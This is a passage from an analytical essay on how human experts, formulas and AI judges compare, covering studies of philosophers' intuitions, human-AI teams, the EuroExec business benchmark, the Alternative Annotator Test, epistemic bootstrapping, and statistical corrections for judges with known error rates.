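An expert can meet both conditions and still do worse than a formula. Kahneman and Klein think formulas have the advantage when regularities are weak, because people miss them or apply them inconsistently, and when an environment is almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention lapses. The case for the human expert is stronger between these extremes, and when nobody has the data to build a formula or the important cues are hard to record.

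Our mathematician's colleague probably meets both conditions for the usual kind of proof. Valid arguments follow strict rules, and students, referees and co-authors have been telling him about his mistakes for years. But he may have learned to look for the kinds of error people make, and he has had much less practice with AI-written proofs.

### Are philosophers experts?

The same two conditions bear on the dispute about philosophers' intuitions. Most of the experiments in which people's answers changed with the order of the stories tested undergraduates. Defenders of intuition replied that trained philosophers wouldn't make the same mistakes, which is now called the expertise defence. Buckwalter quotes Timothy Williamson as saying we should presume that professional philosophers are substantially better at thought experiments than laypeople, since these are a distinctive part of their work.

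In *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) object that empirical evidence is needed to show that philosophers' expertise makes their intuitions more reliable. They reviewed psychological research on expertise and considered what might improve philosophers' intuitions, including practical know-how with hypothetical cases. They found no good reason to think that any of these possible advantages protects philosophers from the mistakes in the experiments. As Buckwalter explains, they point out that a doctor who misreads an X-ray may soon find out, and has other tests to compare it with. A philosopher who misjudges a thought experiment about justice has no similar way to discover the mistake.

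Later experiments tested philosophers directly. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups familiar moral dilemmas in different orders. The order shifted the philosophers' judgements about as much as the other groups', and it also affected which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed. These results are particularly hard to reconcile with the expertise defence, because people who knew the dilemmas well should have had settled opinions about them.

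Buckwalter thinks these results don't show that philosophers lack expertise, because people who are undoubtedly experts fail in similar ways. Drawing on a review by the psychologist Michelene Chi, he notes that experts can do badly outside their own field, make poor predictions, gloss over details, and show bias. In some of these situations, they do no better than novices, or even do worse. He proposes that studying such failures could help us learn when philosophers' intuitions are reliable.

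This may save the claim that philosophers are experts, but it doesn't save the expertise defence, which needs philosophers' intuitions to be more reliable than other people's on the disputed cases. If philosophers fail on those cases in the way experts often do, we have no more reason to rely on them there than if they weren't experts. Buckwalter's proposal seems more useful for mapping where philosophers tend to err, which could tell us where to rely on them.

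### Using both

Clinicians sometimes say that they don't have to choose between formulas and judgement, because they use both. Grove and Meehl reply that when a formula predicts an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts he will do badly, the school still has to admit or reject him. That is true, but it doesn't rule out a third policy, in which the committee sees the formula's prediction before deciding.

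In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI on their own, and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed more promise.

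In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In another on classifying birds, the figures were 81% for people, 73% for the AI and 90% for the two together. If people's and the AI's errors on the hotel reviews were independent, they would disagree on about 48% of the reviews, and the AI would be right in 69% of those disagreements. To beat the AI, people would have to choose correctly in more than 69% of the disagreements, although on their own they were right about only 55% of reviews.

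The experiments in this analysis date from 2020 to 2023, so they mostly tested older systems, but a randomised trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024 had a similar result with GPT-4. Fifty doctors worked through difficult cases, some with access to GPT-4 and others with only their normal resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, but the doctors who could use it had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't.

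Combinations of human experts and AI can do better when somebody designs the division of labour. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, reported by Veronica Hernström and colleagues in 2025, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and marked suspicious areas for them. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Among nearly 106,000 women, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group. The trial didn't test the AI alone, so we can't tell whether the combination would beat it. The combination did beat the practice it would replace, which matters more to a health service that isn't prepared to let AI read scans alone.

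### Executives against frontier models

Comparisons are harder when no outcome will show who was right. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) compared experts with six AI models on business decisions, such as whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy. The researchers, who work for Sovrano AI, recruited 47 people with European business experience to write 413 questions based on their own work. Each question had a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do.

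Two experts graded each answer without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. An answer counted as solving a question if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 for quality and met at least 60% of the checklist. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions. Experts also wrote answers to 33 of the questions, and these succeeded 92.4% of the time. Fable 5 succeeded 39.4% of the time on the same 33, which is a fairer comparison with the experts than its overall score. The graders preferred the human answer to every model's answer 74% of the time.

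Experts met 94.9% of the checklist requirements and Fable 5 met 54.8%. This is a large gap, but the design favours the experts. Question writers had to revise their questions until Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, met no more than 60% of the checklist on average, but nobody removed questions that experts found hard. The experts who wrote the 33 answers had also written the questions and helped to decide what a good answer should contain, so their high score isn't surprising. The gap in quality scores was much smaller, at 4.33 to 4.04. A stronger test would use answers from experts who had never seen the checklists.

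Arnal and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, grade the models' answers. The table compares its average grades with the experts' on all 413 questions.

| Model | Quality, experts | Quality, AI judge | Checklist, experts | Checklist, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
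| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The AI judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did, but exaggerated the differences in quality between them. A company could have used either set of grades to find the best model. But if it wanted any model with an average quality of at least 3, it would have accepted Mistral Large based on the experts' grades and rejected it based on the AI judge's.

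The AI judge also agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with one another. Arnal and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. For overall preference, τ was 0.34 between two experts and 0.47 between an expert and the AI judge. When there are no ties, two graders put a share (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs in the same order, which is about 67% for two experts and 74% for an expert and the AI judge.

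Arnal and colleagues argue that the AI judge's exaggerated scores make it look better than it is by producing a stronger correlation. That can't be the whole explanation, since τ depends only on the order of the answers, and stretching the scores doesn't change their order. The AI judge may be less erratic than a single expert, which would help it agree with people but wouldn't show that its grades were right. Arnal and colleagues also tested only one AI judge, so others may behave differently.

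### Should one standard apply to both?

People often want an explanation from an evaluator as well as an accurate verdict. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) discusses the argument that courts should keep human judges because machines can't explain their decisions properly. Cox thinks people want an "aligned explanation", in which the reasons that justify a decision are also the reasons that led to it. A machine might produce a persuasive justification unrelated to how it reached its answer.

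Cox argues that good human judges often can't provide aligned explanations either, even when they know their own reasons and have nothing to hide. Judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do, which she calls normative uncertainty, and the rational response to that uncertainty can be hard to put into a legal opinion.

Suppose a judge is 60% confident in a legal theory that favours a tenant and 40% confident in one that favours the landlord. She thinks wrongly ruling against the landlord would be ten times as bad as wrongly ruling against the tenant. The expected harm is 0.4 × 10 = 4 if she rules for the tenant and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she rules for the landlord, so she rules for the landlord. If she then defends the landlord's theory in her opinion, she is justifying the ruling with a theory she thinks is probably false.

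Normative uncertainty is also a problem for people who favour machines. They often say that people have a right to a better decision, but not to a human one. Cox replies that we may not know what "better" means. Designers usually have to give a machine an objective in advance, and just picking one ignores the stakes. A machine that always applied the theory its designers thought most likely to be right would rule for the tenant. Cox thinks the important question is how many cases one choice should cover. Self-driving cars need rules in advance because there is no time to think before a crash, whereas courts may have good reason to decide hard questions one at a time.

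Cox gives a reason not to demand from machines a kind of explanation that we don't get from people. That doesn't show that human and machine explanations are equally useful. A judge can leave some of her doubts out of an opinion and still state the facts and rules she relied on, which an appeal court can check. If a machine's stated reasons had no connection with its decision, correcting them might not change how it decided the next case.

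For accuracy, the case for a single standard is stronger. The action threshold depends on the harm of a wrong approval and the benefit of a right one, and a missed tumour is just as dangerous whether a radiologist or an AI system missed it. If a hospital requires 99.5% of the scans that its AI system clears to be free of cancer, it should normally require the same of its radiologists. Grove and Meehl complain about a similar double standard. Some clinicians thought it unethical to use a formula that nobody had tested on their own patients, yet they made serious decisions every day using untested judgement.

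The same standard can still require different evidence for doctors and AI models. We know a fair amount about how doctors fail, and a doctor who can diagnose rare diseases can usually diagnose common ones. An AI model may read one scan well and fail on another that looks identical to us. Its errors may also repeat in every hospital that uses it, while radiologists make at least partly different mistakes. Goldman warns that bias can extend across a whole discipline, so we can't take it for granted that experts' mistakes will differ. But a hospital could reasonably test an AI model on more scans, from more kinds of patient, than it would a radiologist before concluding that the model met the standard.

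The mathematician knows that her AI model judged 80% of her test proofs correctly. She has no such figure for her colleague, whom she trusts because of his reputation and his good past advice. To compare them fairly, she would have to ask him to judge the same proofs, and he might reasonably decline to spend the time.

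## How can an AI judge be compared with human evaluators when the truth is unknown?

The mathematician could mark her colleague's verdicts because she knows which of the test proofs are sound. Researchers who use AI judges often have no such answer key, only labels from several people who sometimes disagree. To decide whether a model could take over the labeling, they commonly check whether it agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. The AI judge in EuroExec met this standard.

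### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. They call the people who label items annotators, and recommend having at least three of them label 50 to 100 items. The test has five steps:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, score how well her label matches those of the remaining annotators, and score the model's label in the same way. For categories, the score is the share of the others who chose the same one. For numerical ratings, it depends on the distance from the others' ratings.
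2. Calculate two advantage probabilities. The model's is the share of items on which it matches the others at least as well as she does. Hers is the share on which she matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's advantage probability is higher than hers minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the money and effort that a model saves.
4. Do the same for every other annotator, and correct for the number of tests, since a model with several chances to win may win one by luck.
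5. Pass the model if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose there are 100 items. The model is closer to the other annotators on 20, the annotator we left out is closer on 16, and they tie on 64. The advantage probabilities are then 84% for the model and 80% for her. If we score each item −1 when the model is closer, +1 when she is and 0 for a tie, the average *d* is −0.04 and the standard deviation *s* is about 0.60. The test statistic is

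*t* = (*d* − ε)/(*s*/√*n*).

With ε = 0.1, *t* is −0.14/0.060, or about −2.3. A model that really fell short of her by the full allowance would do this well only about 1.1% of the time. This figure, the p-value, is below the usual limit of 5%, so the model passes this comparison. With the same labels but ε = 0, *t* is about −0.7 and the p-value is about 25%, so the model fails.

The correction in step 4 makes winning harder. With three annotators, a single win requires a p-value below about 0.9%, two wins require p-values below about 1.8%, and three require p-values below about 2.7%. Our model's p-value of 1.1% would therefore not count as a win if the model had done badly against the other two annotators.

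### How large should the allowance be?

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most. An allowance of 0.2 is large enough to pass a model that is worse than the people it would replace. Suppose the model is closer on 15 items, an expert is closer on 21 and they tie on 64. Then *t* is (0.06 − 0.2)/0.06, which is again about −2.3. If this happened with all three experts, the model would pass even though each expert had done better.

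They also tried different allowances on their own data. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and every model failed on all but one dataset when it was below 0.05.

The paper allows researchers to choose a different ε if they can justify it, for example by the consequences of mistakes. But ε is a share of items, whereas the action threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. A model could do worse than an expert on only 5% of items and still be a bad replacement if mistakes on those items were dangerous.

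Failing the test doesn't show that a model is worse than people, either. Our first model would have narrowly failed at an allowance of ε = 0.1 if there had been half as many items in the same proportions. In simulations where the model and the annotators were equally good, the model passed after fewer than 50 items when the allowance was 0.2, but not when it was below 0.1.

### Results with older models

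Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models: Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current judges. The table shows how many passed with a plain prompt. Llama and Mistral couldn't process images, so only the other four models were tested on the two datasets with images.

| Task | Annotators | ε | Models that passed |
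|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| Relations between pairs of words | 8 crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of tangram pictures | 50 crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 trained annotators | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 trained annotators | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
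| Quality of prompts | 13 trained annotators | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |

Models passed in 14 of 22 cases against crowd workers, in 9 of 16 against trained annotators and, despite the larger allowance, in only 2 of 18 against experts. The tasks also differ, so expertise may not explain the whole gap. But these results mean that "as good as a human annotator" is hard to interpret unless we know who the annotators were.

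None of the six judges passed on MT-Bench, the dataset on which Zheng and colleagues' study had found that GPT-4 agreed with humans about as often as humans agreed with each other. GPT-4 wasn't one of the six, but two comparative tests can evidently lead to different conclusions about similar judges.

Overall results can also hide large differences within a task. On the skin lesions, every model passed on features involving colour but did poorly on those involving shape, such as whether the border was irregular. On the summaries, Mistral passed for factual consistency, while the other models did much worse. The experts had given 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and Mistral gave it about as often. Calderon and colleagues admit that a model would pass if it always gave the top score, so they suggest giving more weight to items with rarer labels.

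Other researchers have since used the test in less suitable conditions, with few annotators or few items from each. *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) had three graduate students label 74 questions of one kind and 72 of another. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators but only ten items from each, far too few for separate tests, so it relied on the model's advantage probability alone. That number can make a model look better than it is because it includes ties. The model that lost to an expert by 15 items to 21 still has an advantage probability of 79%, compared with the expert's 85%.

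*AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a version of the test that doesn't need the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws a sample of items, replaces one human label on each with the model's, and measures how much agreement falls. The allowed drop depends on how much people disagree to begin with. With their default prompt, 18 AI judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings (35%). The share rose to 47% when each judge used the prompting technique that worked best for it.

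### Agreement and truth

All these tests measure how closely a model's judgments match people's, so a judge that shares people's mistakes can beat one that is right. Suppose three mathematicians judge 100 proofs. They are right about 80 of them, but all three overlook the same kind of gap in the other 20. An AI judge that is right about all 100 ties with each mathematician on 80 proofs and loses on 20, so it fails even with the allowance for experts. Another AI judge that overlooks the same gaps ties on every proof and passes with any allowance above zero, although it is right about only 80 proofs.

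Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge, by the measure their test uses, always predicts the majority vote when the labels are categories and the average rating when they are numbers. The ideal judge is therefore wrong about an item whenever the majority is wrong about it.

They reply that the test is for situations in which nobody has the correct labels, and that people's combined judgement is the usual substitute. They recommend using experts where possible, because then the combined judgement is most authoritative, and they want researchers to report how well the annotators agreed, so that nobody can make a model look good by comparing it with careless people. They also offer several variants:

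- If only one expert is available, test whether the model or a group of non-experts comes closer to her labels.
- If some annotators are better than others, give their labels more weight.
- If minority opinions matter, as in detecting hate speech, give more weight to the people who hold them.
- If the correct answers are known, compare the model and each person with those answers, and set ε to 0.

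The reply is weaker for proofs than for preferences, because reporting agreement exposes careless annotators but not those who share a mistake. The three mathematicians agreed perfectly, but they could still have all made the same mistake.

In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two people judged whether pairs of database entries referred to the same thing. They agreed almost perfectly and were right about every pair that matched, but only 82.7% of the pairs that didn't match received the low scores they should have. The researchers could see these errors only because they already knew the answers. Knowing the answers for even some items also lets us correct for a judge's errors.

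High agreement can also be less impressive than it looks. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled errors in the work of AI agents. The people agreed on 86.8% of the labels, and the model agreed with them on 88.0%, on average. But when a label is rare, two people who seldom use it will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance).

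Chance-corrected agreement is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.472 between the two annotators, which implies that chance would have produced about 75% agreement, and 0.538 between the model and the annotators. The model agreed with one annotator on 91.5% of labels and with the other on 84.5%. With only two annotators, we can't tell which of them is unusual, which is why Calderon and colleagues ask for at least three.

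A judge can also match human agreement when that agreement is poor. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used an AI judge to label whether other models gave in when users pushed back. On 30 items, agreement between two human annotators was κ = 0.395, while agreement between the judge and a human annotator ranged from 0.405 to 0.469. The paper concludes that the main problem is ambiguous cases, not a faulty judge. That may be right, but a mediocre judge and two mediocre annotators could produce the same figures.

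An agreement rate also doesn't show which way a judge errs. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) checked an AI judge's labels on facts from meeting summaries. When two people agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge was too lenient 87% to 94% of the time, depending on the criterion. This matters to anyone who would lose far more from a wrong approval than from a wrong rejection. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), AI judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors.

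### Fixed cut-offs

We can require an AI judge to reach a fixed score instead of comparing it with a person. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) does this for judges that assess how chatbots report the news. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance agreement, must be at least 0.67. The judge's F1 score against the experts' agreed labels must be above 0.70.

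| What the judge assesses | Experts' α (bar: 0.67) | Judge's F1 (bar: 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether a response is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The judge met its threshold on political lean, but the experts did not meet theirs. Testing the experts is useful here because it shows that the judge may be reproducing labels on which competent people disagree.

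These bars come from convention rather than from the needs of any particular use. The judge from the opening section would pass with its F1 score of 0.76 in the pool with 300 correct answers, although about a third of its approvals there were wrong. Goldfarb and colleagues' main scores average F1 over the possible labels, weighted by how common each label is. By that measure, a rule that approved everything would pass whenever more than about 79% of the items deserved approval. The same rule would fail on the unweighted average, which they also report.

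A judge that does well on single items may still do badly when we combine its verdicts. The judge of news sources passed the test for both of its labels, but when Goldfarb and colleagues combined those labels into a score for each whole response, the correlation with the experts' scores was only 0.37. Two AI systems that had to invent their own criteria did worse, at 0.14 and 0.16. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus isn't objective truth, and that another equally qualified panel might have set different targets.

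Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, combine a fixed cut-off with a comparison to human evaluators. They had 54 models score 1,994 answers against reference answers, as three trained people had done. They first dropped every model whose scores correlated below 0.80 with the average human score. Correlation isn't enough by itself, because a judge that marked every answer too harshly could still have a perfect correlation. They then compared each remaining model's average agreement with the three people, measured by κ, to the people's average agreement with one another.

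The first step left 36 models and the second left 27. Of these, 23 were within one standard deviation of the human average. The other four were further above it, and Han and colleagues call them "super-consistent" because they agreed with people unusually well. Han and colleagues say they can't tell whether these four are more accurate than people or just miss subtleties that people reasonably disagree about. We also can't tell from agreement alone whether the models that failed made more mistakes or were right where people were wrong. For example, GPT-5's chat version fell below the human range, while the older Mixtral 8x22B ranked first.

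### Certifying a source by its own reports

Running an AI judge twice on the same answers measures only its consistency. Suppose a developer wants to avoid the expense of human labels, so she has a judge label 1,000 answers twice and finds that the labels match 98% of the time. Those labels could still be wrong, since Weinberg's device was perfectly consistent and misread the same samples every time.

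Philosophers call the general mistake bootstrapping. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) discusses an example from Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge works, and no other way to find out how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she believes the gauge has a perfect record and infers that it is reliable, but she would have reached this conclusion even if the gauge were broken.

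Asking a source directly whether it is reliable may provide little evidence that it is. Barnett imagines an island of knights, who always answer correctly, knaves, who always answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. When asked whether he is a knight, an islander says yes. Every knave would also say yes, as would half of the fools. If the three types are equally common, the answer raises the probability that he is a knight only from 33% to 40%, because it rules out only the fools who would have said no.

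Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Many think she may be entitled to trust the gauge about the fuel but not to use its readings as evidence about the gauge itself. Barnett thinks this position is hard to maintain. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads "full", she can infer that the gauge was right. Ten such results would normally be good evidence that an instrument works. He concludes that she went wrong on the first day, when she trusted a gauge she had no reason to think reliable.

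If Barnett is right, the developer can't fix the problem by keeping the judge away from questions about itself. She needs an independent reason to accept its labels on any subject. Human annotators can supply one, even though people are then vouching for other people. Annotators who work separately can disagree, whereas Roxanne's readings could never conflict with her beliefs about the fuel. When the annotators agree, that is therefore some evidence that they are right, although it is weaker if they are likely to share mistakes.

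### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

We can also justify trusting a judge by extrapolating from questions we can check, as Galileo did when he turned his telescope from towers to the moon. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay by Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, considers an ambitious version of this approach, which it credits to Carl Shulman. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman suggested that advanced AI could extend expert advice to areas we now treat as matters of subjective judgement, including philosophy.

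Under this plan, developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different general approaches to forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simplicity. We would test them on questions we can check, such as those in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then trust the answers to philosophical questions from the AI that did best.

The plan depends on how strongly scores on the checkable questions correlate with scores on the philosophical ones. Suppose we test ten approaches and their scores follow a normal distribution. The best will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above average on the checkable questions. If the correlation is 0.5, we should expect it to score about 0.8 standard deviations above average on the philosophical ones. If the correlation is zero, choosing it gains us nothing. Nobody can measure the correlation directly,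 because that would require the answers to the philosophical questions. Even if the correlation were perfect, we would only know that we had picked the best of the ten, and all ten might usually be wrong about ethics.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning may differ between the two kinds of question, and that getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions, but argues that this plan is about as close as we can get to assurance. A commenter on Forethought's site disagreed, saying that we should use careful reasoning to adjust for any relevant differences we know of. Someone replied with the suggestion that we also test the AIs on philosophical questions whose answers we are confident about. The first commenter thought this was an improvement but still too narrow, because "Epistemology is about more than extrapolating from labeled examples". We can also ask whether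 the rules of reasoning that an AI follows are plausible in themselves.

Testing AIs on philosophical questions we feel sure about seems worthwhile, since it could expose an AI with absurd moral views. But such a test measures agreement with us, so it has the same weakness as the Alternative Annotator Test. An AI that had correctly rejected one of our moral mistakes would score lower for doing so.

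Another commenter discussed the essay's example of our belief that stars continue to exist after they leave the observable universe. Nobody can check this. We believe it because well-tested physics implies that the boundary depends only on how far light can travel to reach us, so nothing happens to a star when it crosses. This suggests that to extrapolate from any test, we need a reason to think that whatever makes a question uncheckable doesn't also make the judge more likely to get it wrong.

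Philosophy may not meet this condition. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith suggests that some philosophy, especially ethics, may be particular to humans rather than objectively correct. Teaching AIs to do it well could then be quite different from teaching them science or mathematics, and success in those subjects would be weaker evidence of success in philosophy.

Bentham's Bulldog gives perhaps a 60% chance that we could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, but thinks AIs will likely at least get closer to them than humans do. If AIs do get closer, that is a reason to prefer their moral advice to our own, but the advice could still be too unreliable to justify anything irreversible. Bentham's Bulldog also recommends trusting AIs where very different approaches converge. Convergence would be good evidence if their errors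 were independent, but Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to pick up many human intuitions from their training data, so they could converge on a human mistake.

The essay's other main proposal is for human philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, then for the best of those AIs to grade the next generation, and so on. This assumes that each generation can recognise better philosophy than it can produce, which one commenter said was "not at all obvious". After the first step, the process also resembles bootstrapping, because nothing outside it checks the later grades. If the human philosophers consistently favour a certain kind of bad argument, the AIs may learn to favour it too.

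The mathematician is in a better position because she can test part of her extrapolation. Suppose that her model judged 24 of 30 test proofs correctly (80%), and that it was right about 14 of the 15 shorter proofs (93%) but only 10 of the 15 longer ones (67%). These samples are too small to establish that the model is less accurate on longer proofs. But if the new theorem's proof is longer than any of the test proofs, 80% is probably too high an estimate of how reliable the model's verdict on it is.

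## What can be inferred from a judge whose error rates are known?

The mathematician's 30 test proofs gave her one figure for her model's accuracy. With more proofs, she could measure its sensitivity and specificity separately. She could then use the share of theorems that the model approves to estimate the share that are true, which the tests of agreement don't allow.

Let *θ* be the share of answers in a pool that are correct. A judge with sensitivity *q*₁ and specificity *q*₀ approves a share

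*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*).

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and approves 700 of 1,000 answers, then 0.40/0.60, or 66.7%, of the answers are actually correct. The counts confirm this, since the judge approves 600 of the 667 correct answers and 100 of the 333 incorrect ones, for a total of 700.

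The raw score can be too high or too low. For this judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when exactly 75% of answers are correct. A model that is right 30% of the time gets a raw score of 48%, and one that is right 95% of the time gets 87%. The raw score also understates improvements, since a real gain of 10 percentage points raises it by only 6.

The correction works less well as *q*₀ + *q*₁ approaches 1. Youden's *J*, defined as *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is the share of correct answers that the judge approves minus the share of incorrect answers that it approves.

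| Sensitivity | Specificity | *J* | Share approved if no answers are correct | Share approved if all are correct | Effect on *θ* of a 1-point error in *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 30% | 90% | 1.7 points |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 40% | 70% | 3.3 points |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 50% | 55% | 20 points |

If the last judge approved 56% of a sample, the formula would estimate that 120% of the answers were correct, which Lee and colleagues would cut to 100%. When *J* is zero, the judge approves correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, so its approvals carry no information about how many are correct.

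### How wide is the interval?

We rarely know a judge's error rates exactly. Usually people have labelled a calibration set, and we estimate the rates from the judge's verdicts on it. If the set contains *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ incorrect answers, and the judge evaluates *n* further answers, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁]/*J*².

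The first term arises because the answers are a sample, and the other two arise because the error rates are unknown. Dividing by *J*² magnifies all three. The table shows 95% intervals for the judge that approved 700 of 1,000 answers, assuming people have also labelled 200 other answers from the same model, 133 as correct and 67 as incorrect.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the raw score as the truth | 70.0% | 67.2% to 72.8% |
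| Correct it, knowing the error rates exactly | 66.7% | 61.9% to 71.4% |
| Correct it, estimating the error rates from the 200 labels | 66.7% | 57.1% to 76.2% |

The narrowest interval is the only one that misses the true value. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of a judge like this one, intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few values of *θ*. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

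Running the judge on more answers doesn't help much. With unlimited verdicts the margin would fall only from 9.6 points to 8.3, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

### When are human labels better on their own?

We can also use those 200 labels to estimate the model's accuracy without a judge. If 133 of the 200 randomly chosen answers are correct, the estimate is about 67%, with a margin of error of 6.5 points. The corrected judge therefore gives a less precise estimate than the labels we used to correct it.

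Lee and colleagues work out when this happens, assuming a large calibration set and unlimited verdicts. The corrected judge has the lower variance only if

*θ*(1 − *θ*)*J*² > (1 − *θ*)*q*₀(1 − *q*₀) + *θq*₁(1 − *q*₁).

A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can beat human labels alone only if both are above about 0.854. If both are 0.90, it does so when between 17% and 83% of answers are correct. The judge from the opening section, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80, ties with human labels when four-sevenths of the answers are correct and does worse at every other proportion.

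They also tested seven AI judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous chatbots' replies. Taking the votes as ground truth, they found that none of the seven met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close, so newer models might meet it. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether a judge is worth using can depend on the task.

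However, this comparison understates how much the judge helps, because the correction uses the human labels only to estimate error rates and ignores what they show directly about the share correct. Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information. It starts with the judge's average score and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the labelled answers. A refined version weights the judge's contribution by how informative it is. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, with the best weight, this method never has a higher variance than human labels alone. In our example, it would reduce the margin from 6.5 points to 5.1 if verdicts were unlimited.

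Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because it still works when the labelled answers come from a different pool. Suppose people labelled an earlier model's answers, and only half were correct. The judge would have approved 60% of them, 10 points too many. Prediction-powered inference without weights would subtract 10 points from the new model's 70% and report 60%, but the true figure is 66.7%. The older correction gives the right figure as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models.

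### Certifying that failures are rare

A developer may only need to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. It starts by assuming that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the judge flags too few answers for that to be plausible.

The test first converts the limit on the failure rate into a share of answers flagged by the judge. The judge from the opening section flags 80% of failures and 10% of good answers, so if the limit is 25%, it would flag 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 27.5%, of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. The test then lowers this cut-off to allow for chance and for uncertainty in the error rates. With 10,000 verdicts and 100 human labels, 20 of them failures, the cut-off for a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model is 21.9%, which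 corresponds to an estimated failure rate of 17.0% after correcting for the judge's errors. If we knew the judge's error rates exactly, an estimated failure rate of 24.0% would be low enough. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from not knowing them exactly the "oracle gap".

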